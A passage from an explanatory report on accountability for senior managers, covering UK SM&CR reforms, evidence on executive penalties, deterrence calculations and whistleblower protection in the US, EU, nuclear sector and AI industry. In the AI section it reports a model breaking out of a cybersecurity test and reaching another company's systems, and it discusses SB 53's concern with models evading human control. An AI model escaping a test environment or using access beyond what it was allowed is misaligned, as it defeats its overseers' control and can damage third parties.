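Regulators punished both men for their own acts, Staley for an instruction he gave and Abarca for an assurance he gave the board. The law firm Macfarlanes, commenting on the TSB case, wondered whether regulators would also hold a senior manager liable for failings by the people below. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but there has been no case under the duty of responsibility. This suggests that a written list of duties makes blame easier to assign but leaves it hard to disprove that a manager took "reasonable steps".

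#### The reforms of 2026

Britain is loosening the regime. Most of the changes that took effect in April 2026 reduce paperwork, but one is stricter. Mondaq's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026) explains that senior managers may now break the conduct rules if they don't take reasonable steps to ensure that staff report internally whatever the firm must tell the FCA. A manager who has made it difficult for staff to report bad news could therefore be in breach.

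On 22 October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed to abolish certification, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Firms would no longer have to obtain references from the previous employers of staff in those roles. The FCA argues that firms must still check honesty and competence when they hire. But the study of American advisers found that many people dismissed for misconduct were soon back at work even where their records were public, which is a reason for caution.

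Regulators would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs in advance, but firms would only have to notify regulators of some other appointments. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports an expected drop of about 43% in applications to the PRA. According to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026), the head of internal audit would be one of the roles that need only notification. That would remove an outside check on a chief executive who wants an undemanding auditor, although regulators could still require approval in exceptional cases.

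A bill before Parliament would also remove the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026). Regulators could keep the statements under their own rules, and the regime would lose its most useful feature if they didn't. The consultations close in January 2027, and the regulators aim to publish final rules by the end of June.

### How many executives pay a price?

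In *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions over false financial statements between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% of them had lost their jobs, most because they were explicitly fired. Prosecutors charged 28% with crimes, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

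But this sample includes people only if their misconduct came to light and the authorities decided to act and named them. Suppose one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for accounting fraud. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the authorities act on half of those and name the most senior person responsible in half of their actions. If 93% of the people named lose their jobs, they make up only about 8% of the most senior people responsible for frauds.

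Proceedings also last for years, and some executives would have left in that time anyway. If one in ten left each year for ordinary reasons, 41% would be gone after five years. But most of the people in the study were explicitly dismissed, so ordinary turnover can explain only a small part of the 93%.

Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, examined serious cases from 2003 to 2015, including some in which the SEC had taken no action. They added up each executive's gains from the misconduct, such as bonuses and profits on shares, and subtracted the fines, lost earnings and fall in the value of the executive's shares. Companies fired 39% of the executives when the misconduct came out, and 64% of those found another job, usually at a small private company.

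The average executive gained $10 million from misconduct and lost $26.7 million. But 25.9% gained more than they lost, even though they were caught. That share depended heavily on how the case had entered the sample.

| Source of the cases | Executives who gained overall |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement actions | 2.7% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | 24.1% |
| Corrected accounts with a sharp fall in the share price | 32.1% |

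This is better evidence of selection than the contrast between 93% and 39%, because the method and period are the same in every row. But the SEC group has only 37 executives, so 2.7% is one person. Amiram and colleagues also left out executives under criminal investigation, who had the most to lose, and they warn that their estimates involve subjective judgements.

Fines were a minor part of the cost. The finance chief of OCZ Technology, one of the companies in the study, paid $130,000 in fines and repayments, while his shares lost about $7.1 million in value. A finance chief loses money this way when investors learn that the profits were false, but a manager who ignores a danger may lose much less if it never causes an accident.

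### What shields senior managers

Executives can protect themselves by not knowing about problems. If a law requires proof of knowledge, a manager is safer when her subordinates settle problems without telling her. She doesn't have to order this, because a cold reception for people who bring bad news is enough. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need evidence that she suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. The *Marchand* ruling limits this protection by allowing directors to be held liable for having no reporting system at all, though a system that exists only on paper may still satisfy a court.

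Collective decisions make it even harder to assign responsibility. If eight executives approve a launch, each can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead without their vote. Each can also say that they relied on someone else's expertise. The chief executive relies on the engineers, the engineers on the supplier, and the supplier on its subcontractors. TSB had such a chain of assurances, but the PRA could still hold an individual accountable because one named person was responsible for the supplier.

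A founder with voting control can make her own dismissal impossible. If she owns 15% of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and all other shares have one vote each, she has 150 votes for every 85 held by others, or 64% of the total. The directors can vote to remove her as chief executive, but she can replace the directors. Regulators and prosecutors don't depend on her votes, so punishing a controlling founder is mostly left to them.

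Insurance and indemnity pass the cost on to others. An indemnity is the company's promise to pay an executive's legal costs and liabilities. Delaware doesn't let a company indemnify directors for what they pay to settle a suit brought on the company's behalf, because the company would be funding its own compensation. It does let the company buy insurance against the same payment, and the Boeing directors benefited from such insurance. Directors rarely pay with their own money. In a well-known exception, former outside directors of WorldCom agreed in 2005 to pay more than $20 million themselves. British rules are stricter about regulatory fines, and don't allow a firm to pay its managers' fines or insure them against fines.

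A settlement with the company can end a case before anyone identifies the people responsible. The authorities get a large sum without having to prove what any individual knew, and the executives who negotiate the settlement use shareholders' money to close an inquiry that might have implicated them. Since 2015 the US Justice Department has told companies to identify the individuals involved if they want credit for cooperating, though it has since loosened and tightened this condition. Companies still conduct most of the investigations that produce the names, so the executives in charge have some influence over how senior the people investigated are.

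### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a manager can gain $5 million by leaving a breach uncorrected, and has a 5% chance of being sanctioned for it. If he cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the penalty will deter him only if

chance of sanction × share he pays himself × penalty > gain

If he pays the whole penalty himself, it must exceed $5 million ÷ 0.05, or $100 million. If insurers and the company pay 80%, leaving him 20%, it must exceed $5 million ÷ (0.05 × 0.20), or $500 million.

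| Chance of sanction | Penalty needed if he pays all of it | Penalty needed if he pays 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | $500 million |
| 25% | $20 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $50 million |

Few managers could pay a $100 million fine, so no realistic fine will deter this manager if the chance of sanction is only 5%. Raising the chance of sanction helps far more than raising the statutory fine.

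Clawback helps little if it depends on the same proof of fault. If the authorities take back the $5 million in the 5% of cases where they can show fault, the further penalty needed to deter the manager falls only from $100 million to $95 million. Clawback without proof of fault can deter him more. Suppose the company holds back $12 million of his pay for several years and cancels it if a serious breach in his area comes to light, whoever is to blame. If a third of such breaches come to light, his expected loss is $4 million, which offsets most of his $5 million gain.

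A ban from the industry can provide the rest of the deterrent. If the manager would earn $3 million a year more in his industry than elsewhere for another ten years, a ban costs him $30 million. At a 5% chance of a ban, his expected loss is $1.5 million, the same as from a $150 million fine if others pay 80% of it. Adding the deferred pay brings his expected loss to $5.5 million, more than he stands to gain. A ban would mean little to a manager about to retire, so the company would have to hold back more of his pay.

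Real people also fear prison and disgrace, and many would not falsify a record for any sum, so the calculation overstates the penalty needed to deter most managers. It may describe the worst ones fairly well. Amiram and colleagues found that 78% of the executives in their sample would have profited from misconduct at a 5% detection rate, and slightly more than half at 25%. Everyone in the sample had already chosen to take the risk, and presumably had more to gain from it than their colleagues did.

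### The case against harsh personal liability

Severe penalties give managers a reason to hide problems. Suppose a manager discovers an old breach in her department. She will certainly be penalised if she reports it, but has only a 5% chance of facing the same penalty later if she hides it. Her expected penalty is lower if she hides the breach, however large the penalty is, and a larger penalty widens the gap. Reporting would be the better choice only if it reduced the penalty by more than 95%. Staley and Abarca received a discount of only 30%, and they received it for settling.

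This is a strong objection to a flat penalty for every breach, but it does not apply to a rule that treats managers leniently when they report a problem promptly and severely when they conceal one. Such a rule works only if managers trust the promise of leniency, and a regulator under public pressure after an accident may find that promise hard to keep.

Critics also expect defensive decisions. An executive who may have to prove years later that she took reasonable steps will collect letters, minutes and second opinions, and may turn down a sensible project because she would be blamed if it failed. British firms have complained about the regime's paperwork for years, and the reforms largely respond to those complaints. The TSB case partly weakens the criticism, because the PRA fined Abarca for relying on a letter. If regulators consistently check the testing behind such documents, managers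 have less reason to collect them. The loss of good projects that nobody dared approve is harder to rule out, because such projects leave no record to study.

Punishment can also fall on a scapegoat. The easiest person to blame is often the one whose name is on the document, who may have had neither the money nor the authority to fix the problem. In the 737 MAX case, prosecutors charged a technical pilot. Harsher penalties would make this worse, since senior people would have more reason to steer an inquiry towards someone junior. The remedy is to decide in advance who is responsible, and to give that person the budget and the power to stop work. If that manager then asks in writing for a second test rig and is refused, they have taken a reasonable step, and the inquiry should move on to whoever refused.

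## How well does the law protect whistleblowers?

Evidence against a senior manager often has to come from people who work under that manager and risk their jobs by giving it. Laws in the United States and the European Union are meant to protect these workers from retaliation. But each law covers only reports on certain subjects to certain recipients, and each requires the worker to prove part of the case.

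The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed more than twenty statutes, often after a scandal, and a worker's rights depend on which one fits her report. The invented engineer at the gas plant would probably have to rely on the general workplace safety law. It gives her 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and if the department decides not to take her case to court, she can't do so herself. If the company dismissed a colleague for reporting that its accounts were false, he would have 180 days to complain and a right to a jury trial.

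### One dismissal under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Trevor Murray had those stronger rights. He joined the Swiss bank UBS in 2011 to write research for clients on bonds backed by commercial property loans. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to write reports that suited their business, and he complained to his supervisor twice. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk, and later recommended removing him despite having just given him a strong review. UBS dismissed Murray in early 2012, about a month after the second complaint.

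The Act protects reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and fraud against shareholders, if the worker "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation. OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles these complaints, interprets this as a "reasonable person" test. Murray therefore did not have to prove that the traders had broken the rule, only that a reasonable person in his position could have thought so. The engineer at the gas plant would struggle to bring a claim under the Act, because she would have to connect false valve readings to one of the listed violations.

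The Act also protects only reports to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not protect two internal auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a Seattle newspaper about weak controls.

Murray had told his supervisor, so his report counted. OSHA (2015) explains that a worker must then complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and that the department notifies the employer. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the worker can start the case again in federal court. Murray did so, and his case reached a jury in 2017.

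He had to show that his report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. UBS then had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. This second burden is heavier than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Suppose an employer was cutting staff, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that it would have dismissed a worker even if she had said nothing. That would be enough under the usual standard, but the employer would lose under Sarbanes-Oxley because clear and convincing evidence must be much stronger. Lawyers often put the threshold at around 75%, though the law sets no number.

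The jury found for Murray. Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One* lists the award as $653,300 in lost pay and $250,000 in other damages, plus about $1.77 million for lawyers' fees and costs. Fees and costs were nearly twice the damages, so few workers could have brought this case without a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

UBS appealed, and the appeals court in New York ordered a new trial in 2022 because nobody had asked the jury whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, ruling that a worker doesn't have to show that the employer bore him ill will. A manager who likes a whistleblower but removes him because clients find his honesty awkward is still retaliating.

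The ruling did not give Murray his money, because the Second Circuit set the verdict aside again, over one judge's dissent, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. UBS had also objected to those words, and the Second Circuit held that they were too broad. It gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers before it dismisses a whistleblower. The whistleblower's report has then affected how the dismissal came about, even if it played no part in the reason for it.

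Murray's lawyers claimed in the *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other appeals courts use the broader definition. The New York judges had answered that only three of the cases he cited concerned Sarbanes-Oxley, and that none had considered how to instruct a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). His lawyer told Claims Journal that they were still determined to win (*Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). By then almost 14 years had passed since UBS dismissed Murray, and the narrower definition was binding in New York, where much of the American financial industry is based.

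### Reporting to the company or to the regulator

In 2010 Congress passed a second law, the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives whistleblowers better terms. A worker can go straight to federal court, usually has six years to sue, and can recover double the lost pay. Sarbanes-Oxley only restores what the worker lost, so an employer who loses pays roughly what it would have owed if it had not retaliated, plus interest and legal costs.

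Digital Realty, a property company, dismissed vice president Paul Somers after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He sought protection under the newer law, Dodd-Frank. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he had not told the SEC, and he had not made a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 180 days. A 2011 SEC rule extended Dodd-Frank's protection to people who, like him, had reported only internally. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously set the rule aside because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) quotes the court's view that the law's main aim is to get people "to tell the SEC".

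This reading of the statute is hard to fault, but its practical effect is perverse. Most employees tell a manager first, as company handbooks ask them to, and those who do so get the shorter deadline and the smaller remedy.

Dodd-Frank also entitles whistleblowers to between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects when their original information leads to an SEC action with more than $1 million in sanctions. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% if that amounts to $5 million or less and nothing the whistleblower did counts against the award. The money comes from a fund financed by securities offenders' sanctions, so neither taxpayers nor victims pay for it.

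Another rule, 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of a contract can breach the rule even if the SEC finds no whistleblower who was silenced by it. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* reports a record 11 actions under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, seven of them against listed companies over their agreements with employees. The rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities violations, so it doesn't apply to a contract that forbids staff to tell a safety regulator about a faulty valve, unless the company has also misled investors.

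### The European Union's directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 bases protection on the worker's situation rather than the industry. It covers breaches of EU law in a long list of fields, including financial services, product and transport safety, the environment and nuclear safety. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe the report is true, whatever her motive. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. This might help an engineer who warns that valves meet an outdated legal standard but can't release pressure fast enough. Under most American statutes, she would report that danger at her own risk.

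Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months after that to tell the person who made it what they have done about it. Workers may also go directly to a public authority, with the same protection.

The directive also protects public disclosure, but on narrower terms. A worker can go to the press if she has already told an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can skip the authority if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authority would probably expose her to retaliation or do nothing. Kei Sugaoka, whose name the Japanese nuclear agency gave to Tepco, would have had a good case for skipping the authority because of the risk of retaliation.

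The burden of proof shifts to the employer earlier in Europe than in the United States. A European worker has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered some harm. Murray would have met that test by showing that he reported and was then dismissed. The court presumes that the report caused the harm, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. But the directive doesn't require the employer's evidence to be clear and convincing, so a plausible reorganisation may be enough to rebut the presumption.

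The EU's whistleblower directive offers no financial awards, and it depends on national laws, which were due by December 2021 but came late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five countries for missing the deadline. Germany's fine was the largest, at €34 million. It is too early to say how often workers win under these laws.

### Nuclear power and the fear of speaking

A separate US statute protects nuclear workers who report concerns to their employer or the regulator, or who refuse to take part in unlawful work. OSHA notes that the employer must meet the same "clear and convincing evidence" standard as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Labor Department can order the employer to reinstate the worker, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can separately fine the plant for retaliation.

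The NRC also looks for problems before anyone has filed a claim. Its 1996 policy says that plants should maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise concerns. Inspectors ask workers whether they would report a problem and to whom. If the answers suggest that workers are reluctant to speak up, the NRC can send the company a public letter about a "chilled" work environment and ask how it plans to respond. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee received one in 2016, after the agency concluded that control-room operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns.

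Northeast Utilities, where an employee exposed misconduct by management, faced tougher consequences. Its three Millstone reactors in Connecticut were already shut in 1996 when the NRC ordered it to write a plan for handling staff concerns and to pay for an independent team to oversee that plan. One of the three never reopened. By treating the mood of the workforce as a condition for running the plant, the NRC made staff concerns hard for managers to ignore.

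This approach can address a plant where everyone keeps quiet, which lawsuits can't do because a retaliation claim needs a worker who has spoken up and suffered for it. However, the policy states what the NRC expects but is not a regulation, so having a frightened workforce doesn't by itself break a rule. Staff may also be too frightened to answer an inspector honestly.

### How claims end

Few American whistleblowers win a formal decision. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) read all of the more than 700 Sarbanes-Oxley decisions that the Labor Department made in the law's first three years. Workers won 3.6% of cases at the OSHA investigation, the first stage, and 6.5% of their appeals to an administrative judge. Many lost on legal grounds before anyone examined why the employer dismissed them. Moberly concluded that officials read the law too strictly and sometimes wrongly.

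A success rate of one in 28 does not look like effective protection, even allowing for two caveats. The rates leave out settlements, which may pay a worker well. Some of the claims were also surely weak, since a person who expects to be dismissed for poor work has a reason to file a complaint first.

In 2010, Congress lengthened the deadline for filing a complaint from 90 to 180 days, extended the law to subsidiaries, gave workers a right to a jury trial, and barred employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. OSHA still upholds only a few per cent of complaints, according to its yearly statistics, and settlements are far more common than formal wins.

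It is harder to measure how often employers retaliate. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of compliance professionals, found in its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2021) that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The rise is so steep that it is probably due in part to how people understood the question. The survey counts slights from colleagues as well as dismissals, but even the 2017 figure is high enough to discourage people from reporting misconduct.

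Most award claims also fail. In the 2025 fiscal year the SEC paid 48 people and refused 275, so about 15% of those who received a decision got an award. All of them were claiming a share of the money from an action the SEC had already won, a stage most tips never reach.

| Fiscal year | Tips to the SEC | Tips without those of two prolific individuals | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about 11,000 | about $600 million |
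| 2024 | 25,000 | about 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about 15,000 | about $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | not published | about $158 million |

The award totals come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Dividing the 2025 awards by the 15,000 remaining tips gives about $4,000 per tip. The figure is crude because awards come years after the tips that earned them, and insiders with documents are far more likely to receive one than outsiders who only suspect wrongdoing.

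The 2026 total went to 65 people, an average of $2.4 million each. Smoak (2026), who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still calls the SEC's approach "more stingy" in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The fall in SEC enforcement actions, from 784 in 2023 to 348 in 2026, is a bigger worry for whistleblowers. An award is a share of what the SEC collects, so whistleblowers can expect less when the agency brings fewer cases, even if the percentages stay the same.

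### What a whistleblower can expect to lose

An illustrative calculation puts protection and awards on the same scale. Suppose a senior engineer has a 40% chance of losing her career if she reports, which would cost her $2 million in future earnings. Her expected loss is

0.40 × $2 million = $800,000

If the law fully compensates her in a quarter of the cases where she suffers retaliation, the expected loss falls to $600,000. A 20% chance of a $1 million award is worth $200,000 and reduces the expected loss further, to $400,000.

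| Situation | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No protection | $800,000 |
| Full recovery in 3.6% of cases, Moberly's first-stage rate | $771,200 |
| Full recovery in 25% of cases | $600,000 |
| The same, with a 20% chance of a $1 million award | $400,000 |
| Recovery in 25% of cases, no award, risk of retaliation halved to 20% | $300,000 |

She still expects to lose money under generous assumptions about both the courts and the award. If a quarter of cases are compensated, she would need a 60% chance of the $1 million award to break even. Halving the risk of retaliation helps her more than the award does, which supports anonymous channels and the NRC's practice of checking on the workplace before retaliation occurs.

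The averages also don't show how unevenly the losses are spread. With a 40% risk of retaliation, and compensation in a quarter of retaliation cases, a whistleblower has a 30% chance of bearing the whole $2 million loss herself. Most people would pay a good deal to avoid such a gamble, and she can avoid it at no cost by staying silent.

Employees seem more willing to report wrongdoing when they would lose less money if dismissed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety in American states that raised unemployment benefits. These benefits replace only part of a wage for some months, so even modest financial protection appears to encourage reporting.

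### What reports achieve

Whistleblowing can benefit others even when it badly harms the whistleblower. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American enforcement cases with and without an employee whistleblower. In cases with a whistleblower, companies and individuals paid larger penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators started proceedings sooner. Prosecutors tend to lack proof of what senior managers knew, and an insider can tell investigators who knew what and which documents to ask for. But whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their help.

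*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) tracked companies after an employee had filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA. Compared with similar companies, they became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, for at least two years. OSHA upholds very few such complaints, so a company's accounts may improve even when the worker loses the case. Part of the improvement may have happened without the complaint, because complaints are most likely when misconduct is at its worst, and some of that misconduct would have faded anyway. I would put more weight on the two studies together than on either alone, since they measure different outcomes and find effects in the same direction.

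### Objections to awards

Critics say that money attracts false reports. A false tip can't earn an award, because the SEC pays only out of sanctions it has collected, but sending one takes almost no effort and someone has to read it. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025. The SEC can bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five that year. AI could make the problem worse by making tips easier to write. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to whistleblowers' lawyers, AI was causing a surge of tips, some of which might become "compelling" cases. The SEC's own total, however, fell slightly.

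British regulators rejected paying whistleblowers in 2014, partly because they saw no evidence that payment produced more or better reports. Later research supports payment. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines American court rulings that made reporting fraud against the government more rewarding in some regions than in others. Higher rewards led to more whistleblower lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement, whereas that share should have fallen if money had mainly attracted bad claims.

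The worry that awards encourage delay is better reasoned, because an award is a percentage of the sanctions, and sanctions grow with the fraud. Suppose a fraud would bring $10 million in sanctions today and $20 million in a year. At 30%, the whistleblower gets $3 million now or $6 million if she waits, so the SEC would have to halve her percentage to cancel the gain. It can do this, and it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025. She also risks losing the whole award if a colleague reports first. Nobody can count the people who waited and then never reported, so the size of the problem is unknown.

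The evidence is fairly reassuring on employers' main objection to whistleblower awards, which is that they teach staff to bypass internal channels. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed people who had received awards for exposing drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked inside the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the matter internally. The SEC may raise an award for someone who reported internally first, and it treats a tip as arriving on the day of the internal report if the whistleblower contacts the agency within 120 days. The *Digital Realty* ruling gives employees a stronger reason to bypass the company, because an employee who tells only her supervisor has no protection under Dodd-Frank until she also writes to the SEC.

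## Which laws protect people who report dangers at AI companies?

Most American whistleblower protection for private-sector workers covers reports of illegal conduct, but an employee of an AI company can be right about a danger without being able to name a law that anyone has broken. Few laws forbid a developer from testing a powerful model without monitoring what it does, or from releasing one over its engineers' objections. The engineer at the gas plant had the same problem in the version of the case where the valves met an outdated standard. AI staff face it more often because regulators have written few standards for AI.

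*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect AI staff at listed companies, but only if they report fraud or securities violations.

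California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers every industry but protects only reports of legal violations. Employees can also sue if they are fired in violation of public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks this gives AI staff significant rights. But judges decide what violates public policy case by case, so a worker can't be sure in advance that a court will rule in her favour.

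### What California's SB 53 protects

California filled part of the gap in September 2025 with SB 53. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use, so workers may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

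Under California's *SB 53*, what a worker can safely report depends on her job. Any employee can report violations of law, which now include violations of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about it. If an engineer has good reason to think her company skipped a test it had promised to run, she can tell the authorities.

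SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Falls in share value don't count towards the $1 billion. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

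These conditions have odd results. If an employee expects criminals to use a model to shut down hospital computers, killing or seriously injuring 45 people, the harm is below the threshold. Even if she expects 400 casualties, her report falls outside the definition because the criminals would be directing the attack. Ten separate accidents with 30 casualties each don't qualify either, since no single one exceeds 50. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but nobody has much experience of predicting how this technology fails.

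It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI explains that a court could limit the term to a few members of the safety team, or extend it to everyone in information security, because model theft can be a critical safety incident. A programmer who notices a danger outside her own job has the weakest claim to protection, even though she may be the only person who has seen it.

A covered employee can report such a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate it. The list leaves out journalists and California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers. A worker could easily report to that office instead, and she would lose her protection if the danger breaks no law. Luskin adds that the law doesn't make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal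 authority.

### The internal channel and the remedies

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, they must update the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, they must show the reports and their responses to officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Wells Fargo's directors apparently never saw the investigator's 2004 warning. Under SB 53, directors would have to receive something about such a warning, though a company could still place it deep in the board papers, where they might miss it.

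LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 bans retaliation against her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports an honest hunch and her manager works out who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim under SB 53, even though she followed the company's procedure correctly.

In court, the burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The most useful remedy is a temporary order against retaliation, which a judge can issue quickly once there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the case would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, so a worker need not wait as long for relief as Trevor Murray did in his case against UBS.

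The financial remedies are less certain. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, assumes that workers can recover damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin objects that the statute mentions lawyers' fees but doesn't spell out back pay or damages. LawAI thinks the remedies in the existing Labor Code apply, which supports the law firm's reading, but no court has yet confirmed it. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in every ten and a half minutes.

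A protected report may achieve little. According to LawAI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Reports from covered employees are exempt from the state's public records law. This exemption protects trade secrets but also keeps the public from learning that a warning exists. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports.

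### Why the law became narrower

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected more people. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reports that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that most of the narrowing happened between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) confirms that lawmakers removed contractors. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press he could not recall the details. His communications director said in the outlet's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions.

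Supporters of the early drafts were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower definition concerning. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected workers, including contractors, who report dangers that break no law, although Wiener described such protection as a new step.

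SB 53 gives some protection before harm occurs, contrary to the outlet's comparison table. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a breach of SB 53 at any time. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require harm, but the term determines which employees the law covers, not what they can report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, described two reasons for narrowing its protections: the more people it protected, the more of them might use it unfairly, and developers feared for their trade secrets. These would be good reasons not to protect leaks to the press, but they are weaker reasons not to protect a contractor who writes to the Attorney General, because the state could keep her report as confidential as an employee's.

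Three business associations wanted protection to cover only reports of illegal conduct, so that everyone would know which reports were protected. They argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that "danger" is a subjective term. They are right that a danger test is less predictable, but a worker can apply a legality test only where there is a law. In their letter, the associations also overstated how much existing law covers. They described the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of safety violations and dangers to public health, which it does not do.

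### The proposed federal law

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry. It sets no minimum number of deaths and no threshold for computing power. It would cover reports of AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

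The last category covers most of the gap. Courts have applied similar words to government employees for decades, asking how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill adds the condition that a worker who believes a danger exists must also believe that the employer has failed to respond to it appropriately. A company could argue that it had already discussed the problem and chosen a reasonable course, but the worker would still be protected if her belief was reasonable, even if a court later agreed with the company.

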